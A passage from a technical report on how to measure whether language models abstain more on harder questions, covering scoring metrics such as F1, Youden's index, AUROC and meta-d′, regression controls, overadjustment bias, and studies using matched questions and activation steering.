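FLD also allows a test of difficulty, because each problem's shortest proof has a known length, from 1 to 20 steps. The models abstained more on problems with longer proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.32 overall and between 0.30 and 0.36 for each model. Subject, prompt and answer options were the same throughout, so this is the best evidence in the study that difficulty raises abstention.

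A rise in abstention with proof length is weaker evidence about confidence. A longer proof is easier to miss, and a model that misses it may judge the problem undetermined, so abstention could rise even if the model never compared its confidence with a threshold. Difficulty also leaves a lot unexplained, since abstention could exceed 20% on problems with only one to three steps, far above any model's rate on LogiQA.

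### Could the models have answered?

When the models chose "Unknown", Ling and colleagues removed that option and had them choose between true and false. The models got about 66% right, and Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could answer these questions despite having chosen "Unknown".

Guessing would have given 50%. By the formula above, 66% accuracy on two-choice questions means k = 2 × 0.66 − 1, or about a third. Ling and colleagues calculate this in an appendix and get 32% overall, ranging from 5% to 67% across models and question sets. On average, then, the models probably didn't know the answer to about two-thirds of the questions they had declined.

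Even a third may be too high, because the model made its second attempt later in the same conversation, after a message urged it to pay more attention and said the question could be reasoned out. This gave the model extra time and told it that "Unknown" was wrong.

The original forced run had no such hint. Adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy on the true/false questions by 19.8 points, while the models abstained on 34.5% of them. If their other answers stayed the same, the models had got about 57% of the declined questions right in the forced run, little better than chance. That implies they knew only about 15% of those answers and guessed the rest. Their selective accuracy was about 91%, compared with a forced accuracy of 79%.

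Ling and colleagues add that a partner company ran the models on its own computers, where they performed very differently from the public versions. The rates may therefore not apply to the public versions.

### Wording, position and detection

An instruction to abstain can depend on the model's confidence or on whether any option is correct. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) uses both versions: "If you are unsure, answer ABSTAIN" and "If none of the given choices is correct, answer ABSTAIN". A model that is certain one of two options is right but can't tell which should probably abstain under the first instruction, but it should answer under the second. Only the "unsure" version suits a study of difficulty. The GPT-4o experiment mixed the two, since its prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option.

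Similar labels can also differ in meaning. *CLEAR* (2026), a study of medical questions, treats "None of the Above", "I don't know" and "I need assistance" as three separate conditions, because choosing them means rejecting the options, admitting uncertainty and asking for help, respectively. Even "unsure" doesn't specify how uncertain a model must be to select it. Stating the penalty for a wrong answer, as in the scoring rule of Terven and colleagues, and keeping it the same on every benchmark would leave less room for that threshold to vary.

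Earlier turns in a conversation can affect abstention as much as the instruction does. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested models on questions with evidence that neither supported nor contradicted a claim. Gemma's abstention rate fell by 31.9 points when the assistant's earlier turn confidently stated the claim, while gpt-oss's rose by 41.3 points when the user insisted on the claim. Some of that rise may come from the scoring. The user wanted the model to confirm the claim, and if the model replied that it could not, the study counted the reply as an abstention.

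Training can change how often a model chooses an abstention option, and in different directions on different benchmarks. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) added the option "Cannot be determined" to three benchmarks, where it was never correct. A model with 135 million parameters chose it on 36.5% of ARC questions and 30.7% of questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. After further training, the rate fell to 24.1% on ARC and rose to 69.0% on CommonsenseQA, reversing which benchmark had the higher rate. These figures come from a single training run.

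The position of the abstention option has a small effect on the average abstention rate and a larger one on individual questions. In Ling and colleagues' tests, moving "Unknown" changed the rate by at most 4.1 points. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports a similar difference on a test of social bias, with a rate of 92.6% when the option came first and about 95% when it came elsewhere. But on 7.8% of the questions, the model switched between answering and abstaining because of position alone. A study that relates abstention to the difficulty of each question should therefore put the option in every position and average the results.

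If models can abstain in their own words, the evaluator has to identify the abstentions. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of tests of whether models abstain when they should, uses another language model as a judge. *TIAR* (2026), which uses the same judge, reports that it agreed with human annotators 82.3% of the time. Suppose its errors were equally common on answers and abstentions. A model that actually abstained on 2% of questions would then appear to abstain on 19%, while one that abstained on 50% would still appear to do so on 50%. Such a judge would hide much of the difference between benchmarks. Having models abstain with a fixed response such as ABSTAIN avoids most of this problem.

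### Precision, recall and F1

One way to score abstention is to treat it as a prediction that the model's forced answer would be wrong. Precision is then the share of abstentions that fall on questions the model gets wrong when forced. Recall is the share of those wrong answers that the model avoids by abstaining. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the ten-question example at the start, the model got five questions wrong when forced to answer. It later abstained on four questions, three of which it had got wrong. Its precision is 3/4, its recall is 3/5, and its F1 is 0.67.

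Papers also use these names for a different calculation. *AbstentionBench* labels each question by whether a model should abstain, for instance because the question rests on a false premise, and calculates precision and recall against those labels. *TIAR* uses the resulting F1 as its main measure. This F1 measures how well a model recognises unanswerable questions, so it can't be compared with an F1 based on the model's own errors.

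Now suppose a model has an error rate e when forced and abstains at random on a share a of the questions. Random abstentions fall on wrong answers as often as wrong answers occur, so precision is e. They catch the same share of wrong answers as of everything else, so recall is a. Therefore

F1 = 2ea / (e + a)

This rises with e, so a model with no skill at choosing when to abstain scores better on a harder task. In the nine-task comparison, GPT's error rate was 0.913 on HLE science and 0.316 on MMLU-ProX. If it had abstained at random on 30% of the questions in each, its F1 would have been 0.45 on HLE science and 0.31 on MMLU-ProX. To reach 0.45 on MMLU-ProX with the same number of abstentions, it would have needed a precision of 46%, about one and a half times the chance level.

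A model can do even better on hard tasks by never answering. With a = 1, F1 is 2e/(1 + e), or 0.95 on HLE science and 0.48 on MMLU-ProX.

Other scores have the opposite bias. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) reports "abstain accuracy", the share of questions on which the model either answered correctly or abstained when it would have been wrong. If the model abstains at random, this equals ea + (1 − e)(1 − a), which falls as the task gets harder if the model abstains on less than half the questions. The next table shows what a model would score on the two tasks if it abstained on a random 30% of the questions in each.

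| Score | Value for random abstention | HLE science (8.7% accuracy) | MMLU-ProX (68.4% accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | e | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| Recall | a | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| F1 | 2ea/(e + a) | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Abstain accuracy | ea + (1 − e)(1 − a) | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Selective accuracy | 1 − e | 0.09 | 0.68 |

A model that abstains at random can appear to abstain better on hard tasks when scored by F1 and better on easy tasks when scored by abstain accuracy.

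A simple correction is to take the model's recall and subtract the share of right answers it gave up by abstaining. The result is Youden's index. Random abstention withholds right and wrong answers at the same rate, so it scores zero on average at any difficulty, and perfect abstention scores 1. We can calculate the index for three results from earlier sections if we assume that, had the models not abstained, they would have given the same answers they gave when forced to answer.

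| Model and questions | Error rate | Abstention rate | F1 | F1 if random | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, factual questions with four options | 36.3% | 56.6% | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| GPT, MultiNRC | 80.2% | 13.1% | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| GPT, factual recall | 77.7% | 53.2% | 0.78 | 0.63 | about 0.57 |

On MultiNRC, GPT-4o's F1 was twice GPT's, but neither was far above random. GPT's abstentions on factual recall were much better than random. The index still depends on how often a model abstains. GPT abstained only 33 times on MultiNRC, so it could have scored at most 0.16 even if every abstention had fallen on an error. The index is also imprecise on easy tasks, where recall is calculated from few errors.

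### Accuracy–coverage curves

Abstention rates often differ widely between models and between tasks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first model answers 0.05% of all questions wrongly and about 5% correctly, compared with 8% and 72% for the second. We can't tell from these figures which model is better at choosing what to answer, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was surest of. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare error rates at the same coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered.

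With a confidence score for every answer, a researcher can do this at every level of coverage. They rank the answers from most to least confident, calculate accuracy on the top answer, the top two and so on, and plot accuracy against coverage. The area under this curve is the average of those accuracies. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes the equivalent area for error rates as the mean error rate over evenly spaced levels of coverage.

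The area also depends on task difficulty. If the ranking is random, the top k answers are a random sample of all the answers, so their expected accuracy is the model's forced accuracy m for every k, and the average over k is also m. A model with random confidence scores would therefore have an expected area of 0.09 on HLE science and 0.68 on MMLU-ProX.

The best possible ranking puts all the correct answers first. Accuracy then stays at 1 until coverage reaches m and falls as m/c at any higher coverage c. For a large set of questions, the area is

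m + m × ln(1/m)

On HLE science this is only 0.30. Perfect confidence scores on the hard task would therefore look much worse than random ones on the easy task.

Some researchers subtract the best possible area from the model's area to try to remove the effect of accuracy. For random rankings, the difference is m × ln(1/m), where m is accuracy. This is 0.05 at 95% accuracy, 0.21 at 8.7% and 0.37 at 37%. Lower is better, so a model whose confidence scores are random would look good on a very easy task and bad on one of medium difficulty. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) also rejects this correction.

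They also point out that errors at high confidence have too much influence on the area. If the top-ranked answer is wrong, accuracy starts at zero and recovers only gradually. In their image classification example, the most confident errors were mostly on images with ambiguous or incorrect labels. Wrong answer keys could distort a language model's score in the same way, and they are most common among hard questions.

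Traub and colleagues propose averaging the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly, instead of the share of answered questions. Their measure, AUGRC, has a simple formula:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × m(1 − m) + ½(1 − m)²

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUGRC also depends on accuracy, because a user wants few undetected errors, whether the model achieves that by being accurate or by abstaining well. A random ranking gives an AUGRC of ½(1 − m), or half the error rate. For a study of difficulty, AUROC is the useful part of the AUGRC formula.

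### Knowing what one knows

AUROC separates how much a model knows from how well its confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. It is 0.5 for a random ranking at any accuracy and 1 for a perfect one. It doesn't change if all the model's confidence scores rise by the same amount. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that a general tendency toward high or low confidence can distort ordinary correlations between confidence and accuracy. If the only data are abstentions and answers, AUROC reduces to (1 + Youden's index)/2.

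AUROC still depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. The calibrated model from the threshold example was 50% accurate on both datasets, but its AUROC is 0.5 on A, where its confidence never varies, and 0.95 on B, where its confidence is either very high or very low. The model is equally well calibrated on both, but B mixes easy and hard questions. A benchmark with a wide range of difficulty usually gives a higher AUROC than one where all the questions are equally hard.

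Guessing causes another problem. In *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance*, Vuorre and Metcalfe (2021) imagine two students taking a ten-question test with four options per question. Student A knows two answers, student B knows six, and both know exactly which ones they know. A guesses on the other eight and gets two right, and B guesses on the other four and gets one right. These lucky guesses count as correct answers given with low confidence.

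| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers known | 2 | 6 |
| Lucky guesses | 2 | 1 |
| Score | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| AUROC, equal confidence on all guesses | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Both students have perfect self-knowledge, yet the one who found the test harder gets a lower AUROC. If they had to write out their answers and made no lucky guesses, both would get 1. For the same reason, a language model's AUROC can be lower on a hard multiple-choice benchmark than on an easy one, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model is worse at judging its answers to hard questions.

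Vuorre and Metcalfe confirmed the problem with 100 people and 120 general-knowledge questions. Each person answered some questions by typing and others by choosing between two options. Confidence separated right from wrong answers by 1.56 standard deviations when people typed and by 0.74 when they chose. People who scored higher on the two-option questions also seemed better at judging their answers (a correlation of 0.28), but with typed answers the correlation was 0.12 and not statistically significant.

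### Meta-d′

Psychologists developed a measure called meta-d′ to allow for differences in performance. It applies to tasks with two possible responses, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. Performance on the task itself is d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of positive reviews that the model calls positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative reviews that it calls positive. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 20% has a d′ of 1.28 + 0.84, or 2.12. Meta-d′ is the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the M-ratio, which is 1 if the ratings use all the information available for the decision.

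Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, compared AUROC with the M-ratio for three models on three tasks: judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether the word "the" was missing from it.

| Model and task | d′ | AUROC | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
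| GPT-5, speech or writing | 2.31 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508, speech or writing | 2.30 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

GPT-5's AUROC for judging its own answers was much higher on the easier task, but its M-ratio was almost the same on both. The two measures rank the models in the last two rows in opposite orders, with DeepSeek higher on AUROC and Mistral higher on M-ratio. Across all nine combinations of model and task, AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′, so it largely reflected how easy the task was.

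The M-ratio also depends somewhat on task performance. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures and found that all the traditional ones depended strongly on task performance, while the M-ratio and similar ratios depended on it only weakly. A bigger limitation is that the M-ratio needs a task with two possible responses, so it can't be used properly with four options or written answers, which excludes most benchmarks in studies of abstention.

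### A finding that came from the answer scorer

For written answers, Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, used a measure from information theory: the proportion by which knowing the model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is correct. Cacioli calculated confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer, and tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 8,000 factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions at seven temperatures.

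Earlier versions of the paper reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence on TriviaQA, with a rank correlation of −1.00 between accuracy and informativeness. An easy explanation would have been that a more accurate model's remaining errors might be near misses, which are harder to notice.

The result came largely from the program that marked the answers, which accepted only those that matched or closely resembled a known correct answer. It often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences, missing 53% of the answers that human markers judged correct for one model and 26% for another. Cacioli changed the program to accept any response that contained a known answer. Mistral's accuracy rose from 42.7% to 56.0%, and its confidence fell from the most informative of the four models to the third most informative. The correlation weakened to −0.80 on TriviaQA and was 0.00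 on Natural Questions.

Even a correlation of −0.80 is weak evidence with four models, because random rankings would give one at least that strong, in either direction, a third of the time. The corrected marking also makes mistakes. In a further check across seven models, 18.4% of the answers it rejected were right, and this share differed between models by a factor of 2.4.

A faulty scorer can distort a study of abstention in the same way. It lowers measured accuracy most for models that write long answers, or on benchmarks that elicit them, and makes sensible decisions to answer look like mistakes. Researchers should have people check a sample of the scoring for every model and benchmark, including answers of different lengths.

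Cacioli also measured how much accuracy improved when each model answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about. Llama-3-8B-Base gained 26.3 points and Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 24.4. Ranking the models by this gain gave the same order as ranking them by how informative their confidence was. But the maximum possible gain depends on a model's accuracy. The base model could have gained at most 47.8 points and the instruct model 41.6, so the instruct model achieved a larger share of its possible gain (59% against 55%).

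### Which numbers to report together

The most useful thing a paper can report for each benchmark is four counts, which come from crossing the forced results with the decisions to abstain. For GPT-4o's 1,000 questions they are roughly:

| | Answered | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Right when forced | 300 | 337 |
| Wrong when forced | 134 | 229 |

Readers can calculate forced accuracy, coverage, selective accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and Youden's index from these counts. Researchers who report F1 or the area under an accuracy–coverage curve should also report its value for random abstention. AUROC is worth adding where confidence scores exist, but only for comparing tasks with the same answer format and similar chances of guessing correctly. For two-choice tasks, the M-ratio is better than AUROC. Researchers should collect confidence scores in a separate run, since asking for a rating first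 can change whether the model abstains.

The paper should also give the full prompts, the number of answer options and the results under at least one other wording of the abstention option. If the difference in abstention between two benchmarks disappears when "Unknown" becomes "I am not sure enough to answer", difficulty probably did not cause it.

The counts also show which questions account for a difference in abstention. The overall abstention rate is an average of the rate on questions the model gets right when forced to answer and the rate on those it gets wrong, weighted by the number of questions in each group. GPT, for example, abstained far more on factual recall than on MultiNRC, and nearly all of the difference came from questions it got wrong when forced to answer. Among the questions it got right, it abstained on roughly 9% for factual recall and 8% for MultiNRC.

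## Holding difficulty constant with matched questions and statistical controls

A harder benchmark usually also differs in subject, format and wording, and any of these could change how often a model abstains. Researchers can separate these effects from the effect of difficulty by matching questions so that they differ in only one property, or by recording several properties of every question and estimating their effects with a regression.

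Which properties of the questions to match depends on the claim being tested. If a model abstains more on one of two equally hard sets of questions, something other than difficulty must affect abstention. Showing that difficulty has an effect requires questions that differ in difficulty and as little else as possible. The FLD logic problems come close, because a longer proof makes a problem harder while the prompt and answer options stay the same. Most published pairs fit neither design, because they vary whether the question has a correct answer.

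### Removing the correct option

In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues wrote two versions of each of 194 questions based on Arctic research papers. One version lists the correct answer, three wrong answers and the option "I abstain from answering". The other replaces the correct answer with a fourth wrong one. Eight models answered each version three times.

| Model | Abstention, answer present | Abstention, answer removed | Change (points) |
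|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | +1.5 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | +1.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | +2.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | +3.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | +10.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | +6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | +2.5 |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | +11.1 |

Removing the answer raised abstention by 5.05 points on average. Only the changes for Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra were statistically significant after correction for eight tests.

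The two versions share the question and three of the wrong answers, so they match very closely in subject and wording. But they differ in difficulty as this report defines it, because no model can get the second version right by choosing an answer. The pairs test whether a model can detect that the correct answer is missing, which it can't do if it never learned that answer.

That explains only part of the small average change. Terra never abstained when the correct answer was present, and its overall score implies that it got about 52% of those questions right. After a correction for guessing among four options, it could answer about 36% without guessing. On those questions it could have detected that the correct answer had been removed, but its abstention rate rose by only 1.5 percentage points, so it abstained on about one in 24 of them.

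Some of the apparent failures may come from faulty questions. Language models wrote the questions and checked them against the papers, but no Arctic scientist reviewed them. If one of the "wrong" answers is defensible, a model that chooses it after the removal hasn't made a mistake.

### Pairing answerable and unanswerable questions

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared answerable and unanswerable questions that they describe as "closely matched in difficulty". They drew 500 test questions from each of two sources, and the questions from one source are better matched than those from the other.

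Each pair of questions from QuestBench consists of a grade-school word problem and the same problem with one quantity removed, so both versions share a story and most of the calculation. The questions from AbstentionBench come from 20 datasets and are not paired, as Tsvilodub and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. They don't report a measurement of difficulty for these questions.

Such a measurement would be hard to define. An unanswerable question has no pass rate, so answerable and unanswerable questions can be equally hard only in some other sense, such as the effort they take. A small experiment with people gives a partial check. Tsvilodub and colleagues analysed the responses of 83 participants, who decided whether each of six questions was answerable and then typed an answer or explained what was missing.

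| Comparison of response times | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable and unanswerable, all questions | 3% | −13% to +21% |
| Answerable and unanswerable, common-sense questions | 3% | −47% to +105% |
| Answerable maths against unanswerable maths | 14% longer | 0% to 31% |
| Hard answerable maths against unanswerable maths | 39% longer | 15% to 68% |

The percentages are converted from the paper's logarithmic scale. The overall figure looks like a good match, but the interval for common-sense questions runs from about half as long to twice as long, which is too wide to show whether those questions match. The match is worst for hard maths problems, plausibly because someone who spots a missing number can stop, while someone with a complete problem has to finish the calculation. Participants were also better at recognising answerable maths problems than unanswerable ones.

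Reasoning models' odds of answering an answerable question correctly were about 2.6 times their odds of correctly abstaining on an unanswerable one. Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained four models with a reward that penalised further reasoning after the model had noticed missing information. Correct abstention rose by about 15 or 18 points on average (the paper gives both figures), and accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points. Training therefore changed abstention a lot while the questions stayed the same.

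None of this tests whether models abstain more on harder answerable questions. QuestBench records how many steps each problem takes, so the test is possible. But for most models the paper reports only accuracy on answerable questions, which doesn't separate abstentions from wrong answers.

Results from such pairs may not carry over to difficulty either. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that, in five models, the signal that identifies wrong answers to answerable questions differs from the one that identifies unanswerable questions. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that AbstentionBench has no separate category for questions that have an answer but are beyond the model, such as very hard maths problems.

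The editing method that Itai and colleagues used could produce better pairs for studying difficulty. They had a language model make clear questions ambiguous by removing the phrase that limits each question to one answer, while changing as few other words as possible. A researcher could instead keep a template such as "In what year was X born?" and replace a famous person with an obscure one, then use forced accuracy to check whether the swap made the question harder.

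### The same questions before and after a prompt change

Another design matches each question with itself. A researcher changes the prompt, finds the questions the model now declines, and checks how well it answered them under the original prompt.

*Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) tested 13 models with and without an example of an unanswerable question in the prompt. In 272 cases, a model declined an answerable question with the example after answering it without one. The original answers in those cases had an average score of 0.701, where 1 is a perfect match with the reference answer, compared with 0.745 for questions the models still answered. After adjustment for differences between models, the gap was 0.035 and not statistically significant.

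The threshold model predicts a larger gap. If the example had only raised the confidence threshold for answering, the models should have withheld their lowest-confidence answers, and those should have been worse than the rest. Either the models' confidence predicted answer quality poorly, or the example made them abstain for reasons unrelated to confidence.

Adding examples of answerable questions gave a different result. The newly declined questions had earlier scores about 0.12 lower than the others. The difference was significant, but it depended on one model, Ministral 3 14B, whose 22 new abstentions fell on questions where its average score had been 0.083. A pooled result like this should always come with the figures for each model.

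### Putting difficulty into a regression

Kumaran and colleagues used statistical controls instead of matched questions. They converted 1,000 SimpleQA questions to a format with four options and proceeded in these steps:

1. GPT-4o had to choose one of the four options. The probability that it gave to its choice served as its confidence, after an adjustment based on a separate set of 1,000 questions to make confidence match accuracy.
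2. GPT-4o answered the same questions again with a fifth option for abstaining.
3. To measure difficulty, GPT-4o answered each question 20 more times without the fifth option and with the other options in varying order. The share of correct answers was the difficulty score, so a higher score means an easier question.
4. A logistic regression predicted from confidence and difficulty whether GPT-4o would abstain.

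Measuring confidence in the first step matters because the offer to abstain could change it. The regression has the form

P(abstain) = σ(b₀ + b₁ × confidence + b₂ × pass rate)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts any number to a probability. If b₁ is negative, the model abstains less when it is more confident. If b₂ is negative, it abstains less on easier questions.

With confidence as the only predictor, b₁ was −4.87, so each extra 0.1 of confidence cut the odds of abstaining by about 39%. The pseudo-R² was 0.106 for confidence alone and 0.019 for difficulty alone. A pseudo-R² of 0 means a predictor is no better than assuming the same abstention rate for every question, and 1 means it predicts every decision perfectly. Values tend to be low even for useful predictors.

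When the regression included both confidence and difficulty, difficulty was no longer quite significant (p = 0.053). Kumaran and colleagues concluded that confidence drives abstention and that objective difficulty has little or no effect. In their largest regression, which also included measures of each question's wording and topic, the effect of confidence was about ten times that of any other predictor. Some of the wording and topic measures were still significant, so GPT-4o's abstentions depended slightly on what a question was about, even at the same level of confidence.

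They repeated the analysis with three other models. The fitted rates below follow from their regressions with difficulty as the only predictor.

| | Gemma 3 27B | DeepSeek 671B | Qwen 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate | 27.2% | 82.0% | 43.8% |
| Fitted rate, questions GPT-4o never got right | 44% | 90% | 56% |
| Fitted rate, questions GPT-4o always got right | 19% | 76% | 37% |
| b₂, difficulty alone | −1.22 | −1.06 | −0.76 |
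| b₂, with confidence included | −0.84 | −0.48 | +0.04 |
| p-value, with confidence included | < 0.001 | 0.097 | 0.86 |

All three models abstained more on harder questions, with rates 14 to 25 points higher on the hardest questions than on the easiest. The true gaps may be larger, because the difficulty scores came from GPT-4o and correlated at only 0.44 with scores from Gemma's own repeated runs.

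Kumaran and colleagues excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, which abstained on only 4% of the questions, so their results come from models that abstain fairly often.

### Changing confidence directly

A correlation between confidence and abstention could have some other cause, so Kumaran and colleagues also intervened on confidence. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity while it runs. To find the pattern, they took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly and subtracted its average activity on the 25 low-confidence questions from its average on the 25 high-confidence ones.

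When steered on 500 other questions, Gemma abstained on 66.5% of them with the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence, compared with about 28% without steering. The questions were the same each time, so difficulty can't explain the change. Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7% as the share it answered rose from 33.5% to 93%.

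This is good causal evidence that something closely related to confidence controls abstention. But Kumaran and colleagues sorted the questions by the probability of the best answer minus the probability of the abstention option, so the pattern may reflect a direct preference for or against option 5 as well as confidence.

The same problem affects their estimate that changes in confidence account for 67.1% of the steering effect. Their measure of the change in confidence includes the change in the probability of abstaining, which is nearly the outcome itself, so the estimate is probably too high.

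They also varied the threshold by telling models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated level, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but it was more cautious than instructed. When its confidence was 80%, it would abstain about half the time even at a stated threshold of 46%. Both experiments show that abstention can change a great deal without any change in difficulty, but they don't show what determines a model's confidence.

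### Why adjusting for confidence hides the effect of difficulty

The regression can't show that difficulty is irrelevant, because confidence is probably a mediator. In a hypothetical example, a model is given 500 easy questions and 500 hard ones. It has high confidence on 80% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones. It abstains on 10% of high-confidence questions and 70% of low-confidence ones, regardless of difficulty.

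| Questions | Abstention, easy | Abstention, hard | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Low confidence | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| All | 22% | 58% | 36 |

Replacing the hard questions with easy ones would lower the abstention rate on that half of the set by 36 points, from 58% to 22%. This is the total effect of difficulty, which is what people usually mean when they ask whether difficulty drives abstention. A regression that controls for confidence would show no effect of difficulty because it estimates only the direct effect, the part that does not pass through confidence.

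The results for DeepSeek and Qwen resemble this example. Difficulty alone predicted abstention, but its coefficient shrank by half or vanished when the regression included confidence. For GPT-4o, difficulty alone also predicted abstention far better than chance, though the pseudo-R² was only 0.019.

A regression can't distinguish a mediator from a confound, since adjusting for either can shrink a coefficient. The argument for treating confidence as a mediator is that difficulty is determined first. Whether a question is hard for a model depends on the question and on what the model has learned, and both are fixed before the model forms any confidence in an answer.

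Epidemiologists call this mistake overadjustment bias. *Not always towards the null* describes four types, the first of which is adjusting for a mediator. It cites a review of studies with several risk factors, which found that about 7 in 10 had adjusted each factor for all the others. The remedy is to leave the mediator out. *The curse of dimensionality*, a study of childhood diarrhoea in Kenya, recommends a separate regression without the mediator to estimate the effect of a cause that comes before it.

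Overadjustment can also reverse an effect. Suppose a model is equally confident on a hard question and an easy one. Something must have raised its confidence on the hard one, perhaps a familiar topic. If familiar topics also make the model more willing to answer for reasons other than confidence, it will abstain less on the hard question than on the easy one. In the largest regression for GPT-4o, the coefficient for difficulty had the opposite sign from the one expected (+0.34), although it was not significant.

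Gemma is the only model for which difficulty clearly still mattered after the adjustment. This could be a direct effect, or the researchers may have measured Gemma's confidence poorly, in which case the analysis would attribute some of the effect of confidence to difficulty. Gemma's measured confidence was worse than any other model's at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.63 compared with 0.75 for GPT-4o. Its internal activity also predicted abstention well beyond what the confidence measures could explain.

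A study of difficulty should report two regressions. The first should include difficulty and the confounds, such as subject and format, but not confidence, to estimate the total effect of difficulty on abstention. The second should add confidence, which gives a rough idea of how much of that effect passes through confidence.

### Comparing benchmarks at equal difficulty

Even the right regression on SimpleQA could not explain why a model abstains more on one benchmark than on another. All 1,000 questions asked for facts, had four options and came with the same prompt, so the regression could not measure the effects of format and wording. Those effects may explain most of the difference between two benchmarks.

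To test that, a researcher needs questions from both benchmarks and a difficulty scale that applies to both, such as the model's own pass rate in forced runs. In this invented example, benchmark B has many more hard questions than benchmark A:

| Pass rate | Share of A | Share of B | Abstention on A | Abstention on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 60% | 20% | 4% | 10% |
| 20% to 80% | 30% | 30% | 15% | 25% |
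| Below 20% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| All questions | | | 10.9% | 34.5% |

The gap is 23.6 points. If A had the same mix of difficulty as B, its abstention rate would be (0.2 × 4%) + (0.3 × 15%) + (0.5 × 40%), or 25.3%. The difference in difficulty therefore accounts for 14.4 points. The other 9.2 points need another explanation, such as format or wording. A regression that includes difficulty and a variable for the benchmark makes a similar adjustment.

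This works only where the benchmarks overlap in difficulty. If B had no questions with a pass rate above 80%, we couldn't tell from the data how the model would behave on easy questions of that type. A regression would still produce an estimate, but only by assuming that the pattern among harder questions extends to easier ones. In the nine-task comparison, GPT's accuracy on HLE science differed so much from its accuracy on causal reasoning that the two tasks may hardly overlap.

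### The Delegate Game

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Christopher Ackerman compared two question sets that were about equally hard on average. One had 447 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, which mostly require reasoning, and the other had 500 factual questions from SimpleQA. Each set had a multiple-choice version and a short-answer version.

Average accuracy in the multiple-choice versions was 48%, and the two sets differed by 0.1 points. With written answers, the average was 22.8% and the difference was 4.3 points. These are averages over many models, so one set may still have been easier for a particular model. Two sets can also have equal averages but different mixes of easy and hard questions.

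In the Delegate Game, a model can answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate, and the goal is to maximise the number of questions the team gets right. The prompt includes the teammate's results on 50 earlier questions. Delegating differs from abstaining because the best choice depends on how good the teammate is. If a model has a 40% chance of getting a question right, it should answer when the teammate's chance is 20% and delegate when the teammate's chance is 60%.

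Ackerman tested whether models chose to answer the questions they had got right in an earlier run, where they had to answer every question. The models might have decided whether to answer based on how hard a question looked, so he controlled for surface cues such as topic, length and the share of non-letter characters. For some models, he also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

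With these controls, the correlation between being right when forced to answer and choosing to answer when allowed to abstain was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four question sets. At 0.3, correctness accounts for about 9% of the variation in choosing to answer that the controls leave unexplained. The correlation is weak partly because a single forced run is a noisy measure of what a model knows. When Ackerman used the spread of the model's answer probabilities instead, the highest correlation was nearly 0.5.

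The correlations did not differ significantly between factual and reasoning questions. This counts somewhat against the idea that models notice missing facts more easily than faulty reasoning, which was one possible explanation for why three models abstained so much more on factual recall than on MultiNRC. The other explanation, that the factual questions came with an extra invitation to abstain, is now a little more likely.

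### Real and apparent difficulty

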